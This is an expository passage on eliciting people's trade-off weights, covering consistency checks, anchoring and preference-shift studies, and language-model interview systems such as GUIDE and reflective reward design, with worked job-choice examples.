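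Randomly assigning people to receive training or not, then giving both groups the same decision, would settle the matter. The research plan behind the work, summarised in the grant database Grantome, did include laboratory experiments alongside field tests on how to restore North Carolina's oyster fisheries. Later field work has looked more at disagreements between methods. In *Navigating inconsistent preferences*, Martin (2021) combined direct and indirect ways of asking in a conservation case with The Nature Conservancy and analysed where the two conflicted.

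### When adding up is wrong

Attributes need to be independent here too, as the Lake Michigan analyst had to check. They often are, or nearly so, but independence fails when two attributes serve the same purpose, so that having one makes the other less useful, or when each is worth little without the other. For example, a laptop's speed is worth little when its battery is flat.

Commuting and home-working overlap. Someone who works at home four days a week travels on only one, so a shorter commute saves her little time. In the worst job, the woman would travel an hour each way and have no days at home. Cutting the commute to ten minutes would save her 500 minutes of travel a week, and working at home four days would save her 480. Yet she gave the shorter commute 100 points and the days at home only 20.

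She may have forgotten that working at home would spare her the trip. If so, four days at home should get about 96 points for the travel alone, and Job A scores higher than Job B. Or she may dislike working at home so much that most of the benefit disappears. The interviewer has to ask her which is true. Suppose she says that she has tried it, was lonely, and wants to keep her 20 points.

In that case the scores for both jobs are still correct. She judged home-working assuming an hour's commute, as in Job A, and judged the commute assuming no days at home, as in Job B. But adding the two values would give the wrong score for a third job with a ten-minute commute and four days at home. The total would count 980 minutes of travel saved a week, when the worst job involves only 600.

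A simple test is to ask the woman what ten minutes off the commute would be worth with no days at home, and again with four. If her answers differ a lot, the interviewer can replace the commute with total weekly travel, which is 360 minutes in Job A and 200 in Job B, and use home-working to cover only what she likes or dislikes about being at home. The interviewer then has to ask for the swings again. If no such regrouping works, having her compare whole jobs is better than adding up separate values that depend on each other.

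A curved scale is a separate problem and easier to fix. If the first €5,000 above €40,000 would pay off a debt and the last €5,000 in the range would go into savings, the two increases shouldn't earn the same number of points. The interviewer can ask which salary lies halfway in value between the lowest and the highest, curve the scale to fit, and still add the pay score to the others.

### Refusing to trade

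Some people refuse to make certain trade-offs. For example, a person may say she would not work for a tobacco company at any salary. No finite weight in an additive model can express this, because high enough pay would always make up for the tobacco. An interviewer who insists on a number will get an invented one or lose the participant. The additive model is a tool for people who are willing to trade, and it provides no grounds for calling everyone else mistaken.

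It is hard to tell a refusal of this kind from the avoidance Luce described. Someone who avoids a trade-off leaves the question open and is relieved to put it off, whereas someone with a considered objection has already answered it. She can say what she would give up by refusing, such as €20,000 a year, and she accepts that. Her reasons concern tobacco, not the discomfort of being asked. She also gives the same answer when the interviewer changes the wording or removes the option of deciding later.

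Sweeping statements need more probing. Baron remarks that people find it easy to say that health matters more than money without considering how much of either is at stake. The interviewer can test such claims with small amounts. If someone wouldn't pay €1,000 to avoid a day's cold, she does trade health for money, and she probably meant that she wouldn't accept a serious illness in exchange for money. She may still refuse that trade, but the interviewer now has a clearer idea of her limit.

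A limit can also come from circumstances. If the nursery closes at six, a commute of more than 45 minutes may be impossible, whatever the pay. The interviewer can check by asking whether the woman would accept a 46-minute commute for €20,000 more. If she says she would find a way, the limit was a steep trade-off and belongs among the weights. It is a real limit if she says she couldn't get to the nursery before it closes.

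The interviewer treats considered refusals and real limits as conditions, removes every option that breaks one, and asks for weights only among the rest. The hurried diner applied the same rule when she ruled out anything below 60 for taste, but her choice was a poor guide to her preferences because she would have dropped that cutoff on reflection. So the interviewer should show the person which options her condition removes, including the best of them, and ask whether she still wants to keep it.

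## Checking answers against one another

An additive model turns almost any set of weights into a recommendation, including weights given by mistake, so the interviewer runs several consistency checks before relying on the result.

### Four kinds of check

A cycle occurs when a person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Suppose a job seeker picks the shorter commute when salaries differ by less than €3,000, and the higher salary otherwise. She compares jobs P (€50,000, 50 minutes), Q (€48,000, 40 minutes) and R (€46,000, 30 minutes) two at a time. She picks Q over P and R over Q for the commute, but P over R for the pay. The cycle shows that she is switching between attributes instead of trading them off.

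Someone who always took the better-paid job would never produce a cycle, even though she avoided the trade-off. With only three options, a person can also pass by luck. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so someone who tossed a coin each time would pass three times out of four. With five options and ten choices, she would pass about 12% of the time.

Most of the preference reversals among bets didn't come from cycles. To find reversals with other causes, the interviewer has to get the same weight by a second method, such as asking for a price after asking for swing weights. A mismatch may mean that the form of the reply influenced the person, that she overlooked the range, or that the analyst made a wrong assumption when converting one answer into the other.

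Another check is to ask a person to value two different amounts of the same thing. If her answer hardly changes, she may be saying how strongly she feels about the subject rather than what each amount is worth to her. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) interpret both the dollar figures in contingent valuation surveys and the punitive damages set by jurors this way.

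This check is easier to pass when the same person sees both amounts. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study in which people priced small and large quantities of toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. The difference between the two prices was 2.5 times as large when each person priced both quantities as when separate groups priced one each. An interviewer with a single respondent can't compare separate groups, but she can ask about the two amounts in different sessions.

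Repeating a question after a delay detects answers that depended on a mood, a guess or whatever the person had just been thinking about. It doesn't detect a misunderstanding she has both times. If the delay is short, she may simply repeat the answer she remembers.

### A second price for the commute

In the worked example, weights of 0.4 for pay, 0.5 for the commute and 0.1 for home-working gave Job A (€60,000, an hour each way, two days at home) a score of 0.45 and Job B (€45,000, 20 minutes, no days at home) a score of 0.50. The interviewer asks the woman how much pay she would give up each year to cut her commute from 60 minutes to 40. She says €4,000, or €200 a minute. Her weights imply €500 a minute, which would make the same cut worth €10,000.

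To find out whether this matters, the interviewer recalculates the weights at €200 a minute. The full commute swing of 50 minutes is then worth €10,000, half the pay swing of €20,000. If pay keeps its 80 points and home-working its 20, the commute gets 40 points instead of 100, and the total falls from 200 to 140.

| | At €500 a minute | At €200 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of pay | 0.4 | 0.571 |
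| Weight of the commute | 0.5 | 0.286 |
| Weight of days at home | 0.1 | 0.143 |
| Score of Job A | 0.45 | 0.643 |
| Score of Job B | 0.50 | 0.371 |

Job A now wins easily. The jobs must tie at some price between the two, which the interviewer can calculate. Job A pays €15,000 more, and its two days at home are worth another €2,500 at the woman's own rate of €1,250 a day. Job B saves her 40 minutes each way, so the jobs tie if those 40 minutes are worth €17,500, or €437.50 a minute.

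So the woman only has to decide whether her price for a minute is above or below €437.50, not find the exact figure. That comes to about €60 for each hour of travel she avoids, which she can compare with her earnings. If she works eight hours a day for 220 days, Job A pays about €34 an hour before tax. She may still have good reason to pay more for a free hour than she earns in a working one, but she should be able to explain that reason.

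The break-even price also depends on how much she values the days at home. If they were worth nothing to her, the price would fall to €375. Her two answers would still be on opposite sides of it, so asking her more about home-working won't resolve the conflict.

### Settling a conflict without forcing it

The interviewer could average the two prices, but the resulting €350 a minute would favour Job A even though the woman never gave that price. It is better to show her both answers in the same units, as €10,000 and €4,000 for the same 20 minutes. The interviewer should not yet mention which job each figure favours, because the woman could then pick the figure that suits the job she already likes.

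The interviewer then asks the woman for the reasons behind each answer. The woman may have named a small sum because the question asked for money, as people did in Baron's shopping questions. The interviewer can test this by asking how much shorter, in minutes, the commute would have to be to make up for a €4,000 pay cut. Or the woman may have been thinking of her worst journeys when she gave the commute 100 points, and want to lower that number.

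She may also have meant both answers. Suppose she says that cutting the journey from 60 minutes to 40 would change little because she would still miss dinner with her children, but that a shorter journey would get her home in time. The full 50-minute improvement is worth €25,000 by her weights. If the first 20 minutes are worth €4,000, the other 30 are worth €21,000, or €700 each. Job B's 20-minute commute is then worth €4,000 plus 20 times €700, or €18,000. That is slightly more than the €17,500 in Job A's favour, so Job B still wins. The interviewer was wrong to assume that every minute was worth the same.

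If the woman has no such explanation and stands by both answers, her price for a minute is a range from €200 to €500. This range includes the break-even price, so it doesn't settle the choice, whereas a range of €450 to €600 would have. The interviewer should tell her this. The woman could try the longer journey on a working morning, talk to someone who makes it every day, or come back to the question in a week. If she is still undecided after that, she can choose either job without contradicting her answers.

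If the interviewer pressed her for one figure, she would probably give one, since people can always make their answers agree to end an interview. The two prices would then match, but she would be no closer to knowing what her time is worth.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Suppose the woman lowers the commute's points until her weights also imply €200 a minute. Her answers now agree, but they would also have agreed if she had instead raised her direct answer to €500. Ariely and colleagues studied how people can give orderly answers around a starting value unrelated to what they want.

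In their first experiment, 55 MBA students said whether they would buy each of six products for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average amounts for four of the products.

| | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
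| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, but the correlation between number and price was significant for all six products. More than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which product they valued more, but not by how much they valued either.

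Ariely and colleagues' explanation is that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. She could answer yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle. If she says yes, she has to value the rare bottle above $25 as well. Her later answers are then consistent because she remembers the first one, even if that answer was due to chance.

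The second experiment included a consistency check much like an interviewer's. The researchers played 132 people a shrill 30-second sound. They asked some, hypothetically, whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each, with real money at stake. After each price, a computer asked whether they would accept 5 cents less and 5 cents more. If the replies didn't fit the price, the computer pointed this out and asked them to reconsider.

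Prices averaged 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 40 cents after the 10-cent one, and the gap did not close over the nine rounds. The prices otherwise looked sensible, rising from 28 cents for the shortest sound to 49 cents for the middle one and 66 cents for the longest. The check could confirm that a person meant 60 cents and not 55, but it could not detect that she would have said 40 after a different opening question.

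A check on quantity can have the same weakness. In a third experiment, with 90 students and sounds ten times as long, some students priced the sounds from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. The 300-second sound, which came second in both orders, averaged $5.56 among those who started with the shortest sound and $3.65 among those who started with the longest. The two groups' first prices had not differed much, although one group's first sound lasted six times as long as the other's, and each group then moved up or down from its first price. Both groups responded to duration in the right direction, but they disagreed about what the same sound was worth.

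The researchers also couldn't undo the effect with a second number. They gave 44 students three different sounds, each preceded by a question that mentioned 10, 50 or 90 cents, in rising or falling order. For the last sound, students who had started at 90 cents and had just read a question about 10 asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 and had just read about 90 asked for 45. An interviewer who accidentally mentions a high figure therefore can't count on a later low one to cancel its effect.

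Agreement among people was also a poor test of what the sound was worth. When groups of six to eight students bid against one another, bids within each group moved closer together, but the bids of groups that had started from different numbers stayed apart. The starting number also affected answers in an experiment without money, in which students chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. On average, they would endure the sound for 82 seconds if the opening question had mentioned one minute, and for 162 seconds if it had mentioned three minutes.

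In the third experiment, students also ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their starting number had no detectable effect on the ranking, though a ranking is a coarse measure and may have missed a small effect. The result still suggests that an interviewer could compare the woman's price for a minute with things that played no part in the interview. If she says she would pay €60 to avoid an hour of travel but always takes the slow train to save €10, she should consider whether the two situations really differ.

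Later attempts to repeat these results have disagreed. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that Bergman and colleagues found the effect for five of six products in Sweden, while Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found it for none of six. Maniadis, Tufano and List also failed to repeat an experiment with unpleasant experiences. In their own replications, with 392 participants, Yoon and colleagues found strong effects, near the middle of the range of those in earlier studies. They tested whether how participants got their number or whether the task was part of a class could explain the disagreement, and neither did.

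Reviews of many studies suggest that the anchoring effect is real but often smaller than the first results implied. Maniadis also took part in a meta-analysis of 53 studies on buying and selling prices, which found a moderate overall effect that was larger when the starting number was not random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers all kinds of judgements and reports a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but a smaller effect, or none, for random numbers. An irrelevant number is therefore unlikely to triple a price in most interviews, and an obviously random one may have no effect.

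The numbers an interviewer mentions are not random, though, and a respondent who hears "€10,000" may reasonably take it as a hint about what a shorter commute is worth. It was therefore right to ask the woman for her own price before telling her what her weights implied. A second session could start with a question about minutes instead of money. If the two sessions agreed, that would be better evidence than any number of matching answers that followed from the same opening figure.

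### Weights that follow the decision

People can also become consistent by changing what they value to fit the option they are about to choose. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs from −5 to +5 before seeing any offers. The students then chose between a job with a short commute and a private office and one with better pay and longer holidays. They rated the features again right after choosing and a week later.

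The researchers combined the ratings into one score for how strongly the ratings supported the job each student chose. The average score was 0.41 before the offers, 0.95 at the decision and 0.10 a week later. The first and last averages did not differ significantly. By the time they chose, the students liked the good features of their chosen job more and minded its bad ones less, but this change had disappeared a week later.

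The students also rated how important each attribute was, from 0 to 8, and these ratings recovered less completely. Ratings for attributes on which the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 at the decision and were still only 4.8 a week later. Ratings for attributes on which it was better rose from 5.7 to 5.9, then fell to 5.2. The gap narrowed from 1.3 points to 0.4, but mostly because the advantages lost weight, while the drawbacks regained little. This is less reassuring for an interviewer who needs weights than the paper's title suggests.

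In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and repeated their ratings 10 to 15 minutes later. Simon and colleagues report that ratings returned to their starting level in three of the four groups of choosers, but not in the largest, the students who took the better-paid job in the first choice despite its cubicle and longer commute. The researchers had no clear explanation for this. Fifteen minutes is therefore too short a delay before repeating a question. A week seems safer, though the evidence for it comes from 28 students.

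All these jobs were imaginary, and the students learned before the last ratings that the offers no longer existed, so they had no reason to keep thinking about them. Simon and colleagues accept that the shift may last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as the woman with two real offers probably will. They also see the shift as useful, because it lets people make a close decision with some confidence without binding them in later ones.

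The ratings shifted further towards the job that students already tended to favour, so there is no sign that the process reversed anyone's preference. But it could make a close decision look clear. If the woman gives her weights after she has begun to lean towards Job B, that leaning may cause the weights to favour Job B strongly. The interviewer should ask for the weights before the woman compares the two complete offers, and again a week later, mixing in other questions so that she is less likely to recognise the repeated ones. If she gives the commute much more weight on the day she nearly accepts Job B than on the other two occasions, the interviewer should show her all three answers.

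### Preventing inconsistency by design

A different approach is to design the elicitation so that inconsistent answers can't occur. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) support this in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, arguing that developers who want AI systems to follow human goals should rely less on observed behaviour and more on principles people have agreed in advance. Transitivity is one of their main examples. People readily accept it as a rule, yet studies often find them breaking it, especially when they have many options. Rodemann and colleagues think this usually happens because people lose track, and a system that copied their choices would copy the inconsistencies too.

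Jansen and others published a recommended method in 2022. After each answer, the program works out every comparison that follows from the answers so far and never asks about those pairs. The final ranking is therefore always transitive, and the person answers fewer questions. Five jobs make ten pairs, but four answers can be enough to rank them.

The job seeker who preferred Q to P, R to Q and P to R illustrates the drawback. The program would ask her about two of these pairs and fill in the third. If it starts with P against Q and Q against R, her best job is R. If it starts with Q against R and P against R, her best job is P. If it starts with P against Q and P against R, her best job is Q. Transitivity requires changing one of her three answers but doesn't determine which, so her ranking depends on the order of the questions. The program also doesn't detect the inconsistency, and someone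 who answered at random would get an equally tidy ranking.

If Rodemann and colleagues are right that people mostly break the rule by oversight, the interviewer can correct these mistakes and keep this information by showing the job seeker her cycle and asking which answer she wants to change. She may notice that she ignored pay in two of the comparisons and decide what €2,000 is worth to her. A program can still skip most of the implied pairs to save time, as long as it asks a few of them and shows her any contradiction.

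Neither correction should be used in a forecast, and Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that learning from observed behaviour has advantages when the goal is good prediction. For design, their argument supports transitivity as a requirement that most people would accept for themselves. It doesn't help with the fault that Ariely and colleagues found, because the students who offered $56 for a keyboard and $26 for a trackball ranked the products consistently, and so did those who offered $16 and $9.

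## Conducting the interview with a language model

An interviewer who followed every step so far would need to hold several sessions, do some arithmetic between questions, and ask for the same judgement in new words a week later. A language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, can do much of this work cheaply and at any hour. After the job seeker has listed her own objectives, it can suggest others she has left out. It can also follow up a vague answer, describe the choice again with the other job as the starting point, summarise what she has said, and write a dozen consistency checks.

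But a fluent conversation may leave out the most important parts of the code. The model may ask how important pay is without stating a range, or accept the first figure the respondent gives. The designer may also use the model's guesses about her to ask fewer questions.

### Fewer questions and a partly built preference

Carenini and Poole warned in 2002 about a shortcut in which a system borrows the preferences of similar users instead of taking the new user through a full interview. The system can then ask fewer and simpler questions, such as which of two things matters more, but not by how much. They argue that someone who answers such questions builds only part of a preference, so she may not understand or accept advice based on the whole preference.

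Suppose a system matches the job seeker to earlier users with young children and uses their weights, which happen to be the same ones she gave in the long interview. After two questions it recommends Job B, which pays €15,000 less. She can take the advice on trust or ignore it, but she can't say what is wrong with it, because she has never worked out that these weights imply a minute of commuting is worth €500, or noticed that she would give up only €4,000 to save 20 minutes.

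This is an argument, not an experimental result. People often follow advice without repeating the adviser's reasoning, and a good explanation might be enough. Carenini and Poole themselves suggest that a detailed explanation of the advice could prompt some of the construction that the short interview left out. They also suggest measuring how much each question contributes to construction and keeping the ones that contribute most, but they leave that measure to future research. To test their warning directly, researchers could give people the same recommendation after a short or a long interview, then compare how well they could explain it and whether they kept to it.

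For forecasts, they expected the shortcut to work well, and a recent experiment supports them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people two years after they had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset. The researchers trained one model to adapt to each person's own ratings and another on everyone's ratings together. In blind conversations, participants preferred both to a generic model, but the personal version had only a small advantage over the pooled one, so other people's preferences were a good guide to what a participant would like. Yet when asked about the methods, participants were more favourable to systems that ask for preferences than to systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This is only a stated attitude, but it is consistent with the worry about acceptance.

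### How a program picks its next question

Newer systems have a precise rule for deciding what to ask. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to word questions and interpret replies, while a separate program keeps an explicit model of the user's preferences. In its example, where the user is choosing an investment portfolio, the program stores 200 candidate sets of weights for considerations such as risk and fees, and gives each set a probability. It scores portfolios by a weighted sum like the job seeker's.

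Each answer shifts the probabilities of the candidate sets, but one surprising answer doesn't rule any of them out. Suppose portfolio A scores 0.2 higher than portfolio B under one candidate set and 0.2 lower under another, and both sets start out equally likely. If the user picks A, GUIDE's formula makes the first set about 60% likely and the second about 40%, considering only those two.

Users can also state rules, such as a limit on risk. The system removes every portfolio that breaks a firm rule, as the interviewer did with considered refusals. If an otherwise high-scoring portfolio breaks a rule, the system can ask the user whether the rule is firm and where its limit lies. If the user's choices keep breaking a firm rule, the system relaxes the rule without asking, whereas an interviewer would raise the conflict with the person.

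GUIDE chooses its next question mainly by expected information gain:

gain(q) = H − Σ P(o) H(o).

H measures the uncertainty in the program's estimate of how the user ranks the options. P(o) is the probability of answer o to question q, and H(o) is the uncertainty that would remain after that answer. With two jobs there are only two strict rankings. If the program assigns them equal probability, H is one bit, and a question that reveals the user's ranking gains the whole bit. If data from earlier users make one ranking 95% likely, H is only 0.29 bits, and no question can have an expected gain larger than that. There is then little reason to ask the woman anything, even if she has never thought about the trade-off.

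The formula measures what a question adds to the program's estimate. Carenini and Poole wanted a measure of what it adds to the person's own preference, and a question can score high on one measure and low on the other. GUIDE does limit the effect of other people's data. It draws on a national survey of investors, but a developer must review the resulting assumptions before GUIDE uses them, and GUIDE withholds them while it is still learning which considerations matter to the user.

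Another of its questions compares two considerations directly. Unless the wording states how much each could change, the user may weight their importance without taking those ranges into account. The explicit weights make this mistake easier to catch, because an interviewer can convert them into prices and show them to the user.

### Simulated users with finished preferences

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, including a cautious retiree and an aggressive young saver. Each had a hidden set of fixed weights, which a language model turned into natural-sounding replies. After every question, GUIDE recommended one of 75 portfolios, and the researchers measured regret, meaning how much less that portfolio was worth to the investor than the best one available.

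GUIDE's average regret fell from 0.278 after the first question to 0.038 after the fifth, when two earlier systems had regrets of 0.560 and 0.461. GUIDE's regret then rose to 0.081 after the fifteenth question, while a version limited to choices between pairs ended at 0.027. The researchers attribute the rise to late questions of a different type, which can disturb weights that already fit. In normal use, GUIDE would stop once its uncertainty levelled off.

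These investors lose nothing when the interview stops early, because their weights were set before the conversation and no question could change them. The weights also combined additively, as GUIDE assumes. The test shows that GUIDE can recover preferences of this kind, which is necessary for a useful interview, but it can't show whether talking to GUIDE helps anyone form a preference. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

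Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask better questions about films. They also started from finished preferences, using profiles that a language model had written from people's film ratings. They removed one piece of a profile at a time, beginning with the most specific, and had a model write a question that would recover each piece. They then trained a smaller model to work in reverse, from an empty profile to a full one, so that it learned to ask about genres before directors.

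In the test, a simulated user answered up to ten questions from the profile. If the profile didn't cover a question, the program recorded "No Preference" and moved on. Training raised the overlap between the rebuilt profile and the original from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording.

A real person who has never considered whether she minds subtitles may begin to form a view when a system asks, so such a question could be the most useful one in the interview. But this test gives no credit for it, and the training data contain no examples of it, because every training question is about something already in the profile. A model trained this way learns to find preferences but gets no practice in helping people build them.

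Simulated users are still useful in development. As with Huber and colleagues' imaginary ski company, the designer knows the right weights, so she can test whether the system recovers them before a person relies on it. She could also simulate a user whose preferences change with the questions, but she would have to decide in advance how they change, which is what a study of construction is supposed to show.

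Simulations are also poor substitutes for particular people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but on individual judgements they fell far below the consistency that people showed with themselves. They also discussed different topics, varied much less from one another, and were more biased towards answers in particular positions on the screen.

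### A dialogue meant to prompt reflection

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) designed a system specifically for constructed preferences and tested it on people. The system learns what a person means by a value such as respect, so that an AI agent can act on that meaning. In their first study, the agent moved around a small grid of orchards, picking apples and collecting garbage, while three other agents had orchards of their own. The system's dialogue with the person has five steps.

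1. The program groups recorded episodes of the agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person the most typical episode from each group. She therefore sees varied behaviour and not several versions of the same thing.
2. She says whether the agent was respectful in each episode, and explains why in her own words.
3. The language model guesses which features she is using. It might suggest that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard.
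4. The model lists other features she could consider, such as whether the agent collects garbage before it picks apples. She explains why each one does or doesn't matter. If this changes her view, she goes back to the examples.
5. When she says her view is stable, the model estimates how likely she is to call each episode in a second set respectful. It then asks her about the episode with the highest uncertainty, 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are its probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1.

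The full conversation then serves as the model's instructions for judging new episodes.

The interview follows several of the building code's guidelines. The guess in step 3 shows her what her judgements imply, and she can object to it. The alternatives in step 4 may remind her of something she left out, and she sees them only after giving her own reasons. Step 5 fits the code less well because it looks for episodes where the model is uncertain, which may not be the ones where she is torn. If she hesitated over an episode but the model gives it a probability of 0.95, it won't come up.

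Blair and colleagues ran the system on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo defined respectful behaviour in the orchards, and nine others decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The dialogues took about 16 and 18 minutes on average, respectively. Participants then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers compared the labels on 20 of them with predictions from the system, from a version that used explained examples without the reflective dialogue, and from small neural networks that learned from labels alone.

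| Source of the predictions | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are measured in balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points in the first study, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 13. It added 12 points in the second, but with only nine people the interval ran from 4 to 27.

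The dialogue did best where people disagreed most. Participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only two participants used the same set. In the car dilemmas, where they agreed more, a network trained on a person's own labels was 14 points more accurate than the dialogue. Giving 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes at the participants' average pace, less than half as long as the dialogue. The dialogue would have been a poor use of their time if the only aim had been to predict more labels.

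### What the accuracy gain measures

Participants labelled the scenarios only after the dialogue, which makes the gain in accuracy hard to interpret. The dialogue may have helped people express a view they already held or reach a more considered one. It may also have given them a view based on the model's suggestions, which the model could then predict because those suggestions were in its record of the conversation.

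Suppose a participant starts out thinking that the agent is disrespectful only when it enters someone else's orchard. The model suggests that leaving garbage behind might be disrespectful too, and she agrees, which changes her verdict on 4 of the 20 test scenarios. A version that had learned her original view perfectly, but had no record of the suggestion, would get 16 right, or 80%. The reflective version could score 100%. The entire 20-point gain would come from her change of mind, whether or not the change was an improvement.

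Something like this happened to some participants. In interviews afterwards, five said the suggested alternatives had led them to reconsider or revise their definition of respect, while at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues consider this a strength of the dialogue. They may be right, but a participant could also have adopted a feature simply because it was on the screen, just as some students may have ticked objectives simply because they were on a supplied list.

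Some evidence suggests that changes of mind don't explain the whole gain. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, appear to have gone back through the examples because their view had changed. The gain was no smaller in the second study, even though fewer participants did this. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when these are already fixed. This is plausible but far from settled, because the second study had only nine participants.

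A better test would have participants label equivalent batches of scenarios before the dialogue, just after it, and a week later. Another group would label the same batches without the reflective part, because labelling can itself build a preference. If the change after the dialogue had disappeared a week later, as the change in job ratings did in Simon and colleagues' first experiment, the dialogue would have had little lasting effect on what people want. If the change persisted, someone would still have to ask participants why they now judged differently and whether they endorsed the reasons.

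### Follow-up questions and summaries

One of the main reasons to use a language model as an interviewer is that it can pick follow-up questions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how much those questions help with prediction. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten core questions on fixed psychological topics and three to five follow-ups that quoted the participant. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and another model tried to predict their answers from the interview transcripts.

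The model was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript, 38.8% with the interviewer's summary, and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the model scored 40.2% with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance.

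The researchers had a third model examine the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas to find out what had gone wrong. For 85% of the errors, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. When a transcript did contain related evidence, the option the evidence supported matched the person's answer less often than the most common answer did. However, the transcripts did make it easier to identify people's personality types.

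One explanation is that the interview covered the wrong things. A story about a time when someone was loyal shows that she values loyalty, but not how much honesty she would sacrifice for it. The job seeker's weights came from questions about specific changes in pay and travel, and an hour of talk about her character would not have replaced those questions. Alternatively, many participants may have formed their views on these dilemmas only when they read them, so no earlier transcript could have contained those views. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

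Some of the errors may also be unavoidable. Su and colleagues treated each participant's answers as the truth, but people are not perfectly consistent, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. More importantly for design, they measured prediction, so their results don't rule out that a good follow-up question helps the person who answers it.

Giving people feedback after each choice has worked better. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) gave 450 people moral dilemmas and 449 people pairs of films. Each person made 20 choices. After every choice, some participants saw three statements about what the system had inferred from it, for instance that they liked emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could correct its strength. This resembles the building code's remedy of showing people the weights their judgements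 imply, except that here people can correct the inferences immediately and in ordinary words.

| | Dilemmas: gain in accuracy | Films: gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each statement | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Correct the strength of each statement | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

These gains are relative to a system that learned from the choices alone. Participants also compared a summary of their preferences that used their corrections with one that did not, and every group favoured the one that did. This includes the people who kept or removed statements about films, even though their corrections had not improved the predictions.

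An interviewer shouldn't treat "yes, that's me" as proof that a summary is right. People may like a summary because it repeats statements they approved a few minutes earlier. They may also recognise what they would like to be true of themselves, which could matter for design even if it doesn't predict which film they'll choose tonight. The accuracy gains should also be treated with some caution, because participants made the predicted choices in the same short session as the corrections and may have begun to choose in line with the statements. An interviewer can make a summary easier to test by including a consequence. For example, "You would give up €10,000 a year to save 20 minutes each way" is easier to reject than "You care about your commute."

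### Letting the model answer for the person

Some systems ask a person for a short description of what she wants and then put the detailed questions to a language model in her place. A program then uses the model's prices or comparisons to calculate how much each option is worth to her. This takes the 2002 shortcut to its limit, since she answers almost no questions herself. It also assumes that the model's answers are consistent with one another.

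Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked that assumption for six models. They wrote nine descriptions of preferences and had the models value flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. In the first, the models estimated the most a person with those preferences would pay for an item. In the second, the models were given two offers with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

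The first kind of answer implies the second. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $350 for flight Y, which costs $280. X leaves her $100 better off and Y only $70, so Y would have to become $30 cheaper to match X. If the model says that Y could cost $20 more and still match X, the two answers differ by $50 and favour different flights. Gamblers in the Las Vegas casino showed the same kind of preference reversal.

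The researchers had each model answer every question 15 times to average out random variation. For all six models, they rejected the hypothesis that a single set of dollar values could explain the averages. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. Between 42% and 88% of the comparisons between the two kinds of question showed a statistically detectable mismatch, depending on the model. Clear reversals were rarer, at 2% to 12.5%.

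Ford and colleagues collected no human data, so their audit doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Comparing their figures with the reversal rates in earlier experiments wouldn't settle whether they are, because psychologists often chose pairs of bets that were likely to produce reversals. Ford's team recommends asking people and models the same questions. They also point out that a perfectly consistent model could still assign values that the person would reject.

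More importantly, when a person's two answers don't match, an interviewer can show her both and ask for her reasons. A model will also give a reason when asked, but that doesn't mean the person has decided anything. Repeating the questions 15 times didn't remove the mismatches.

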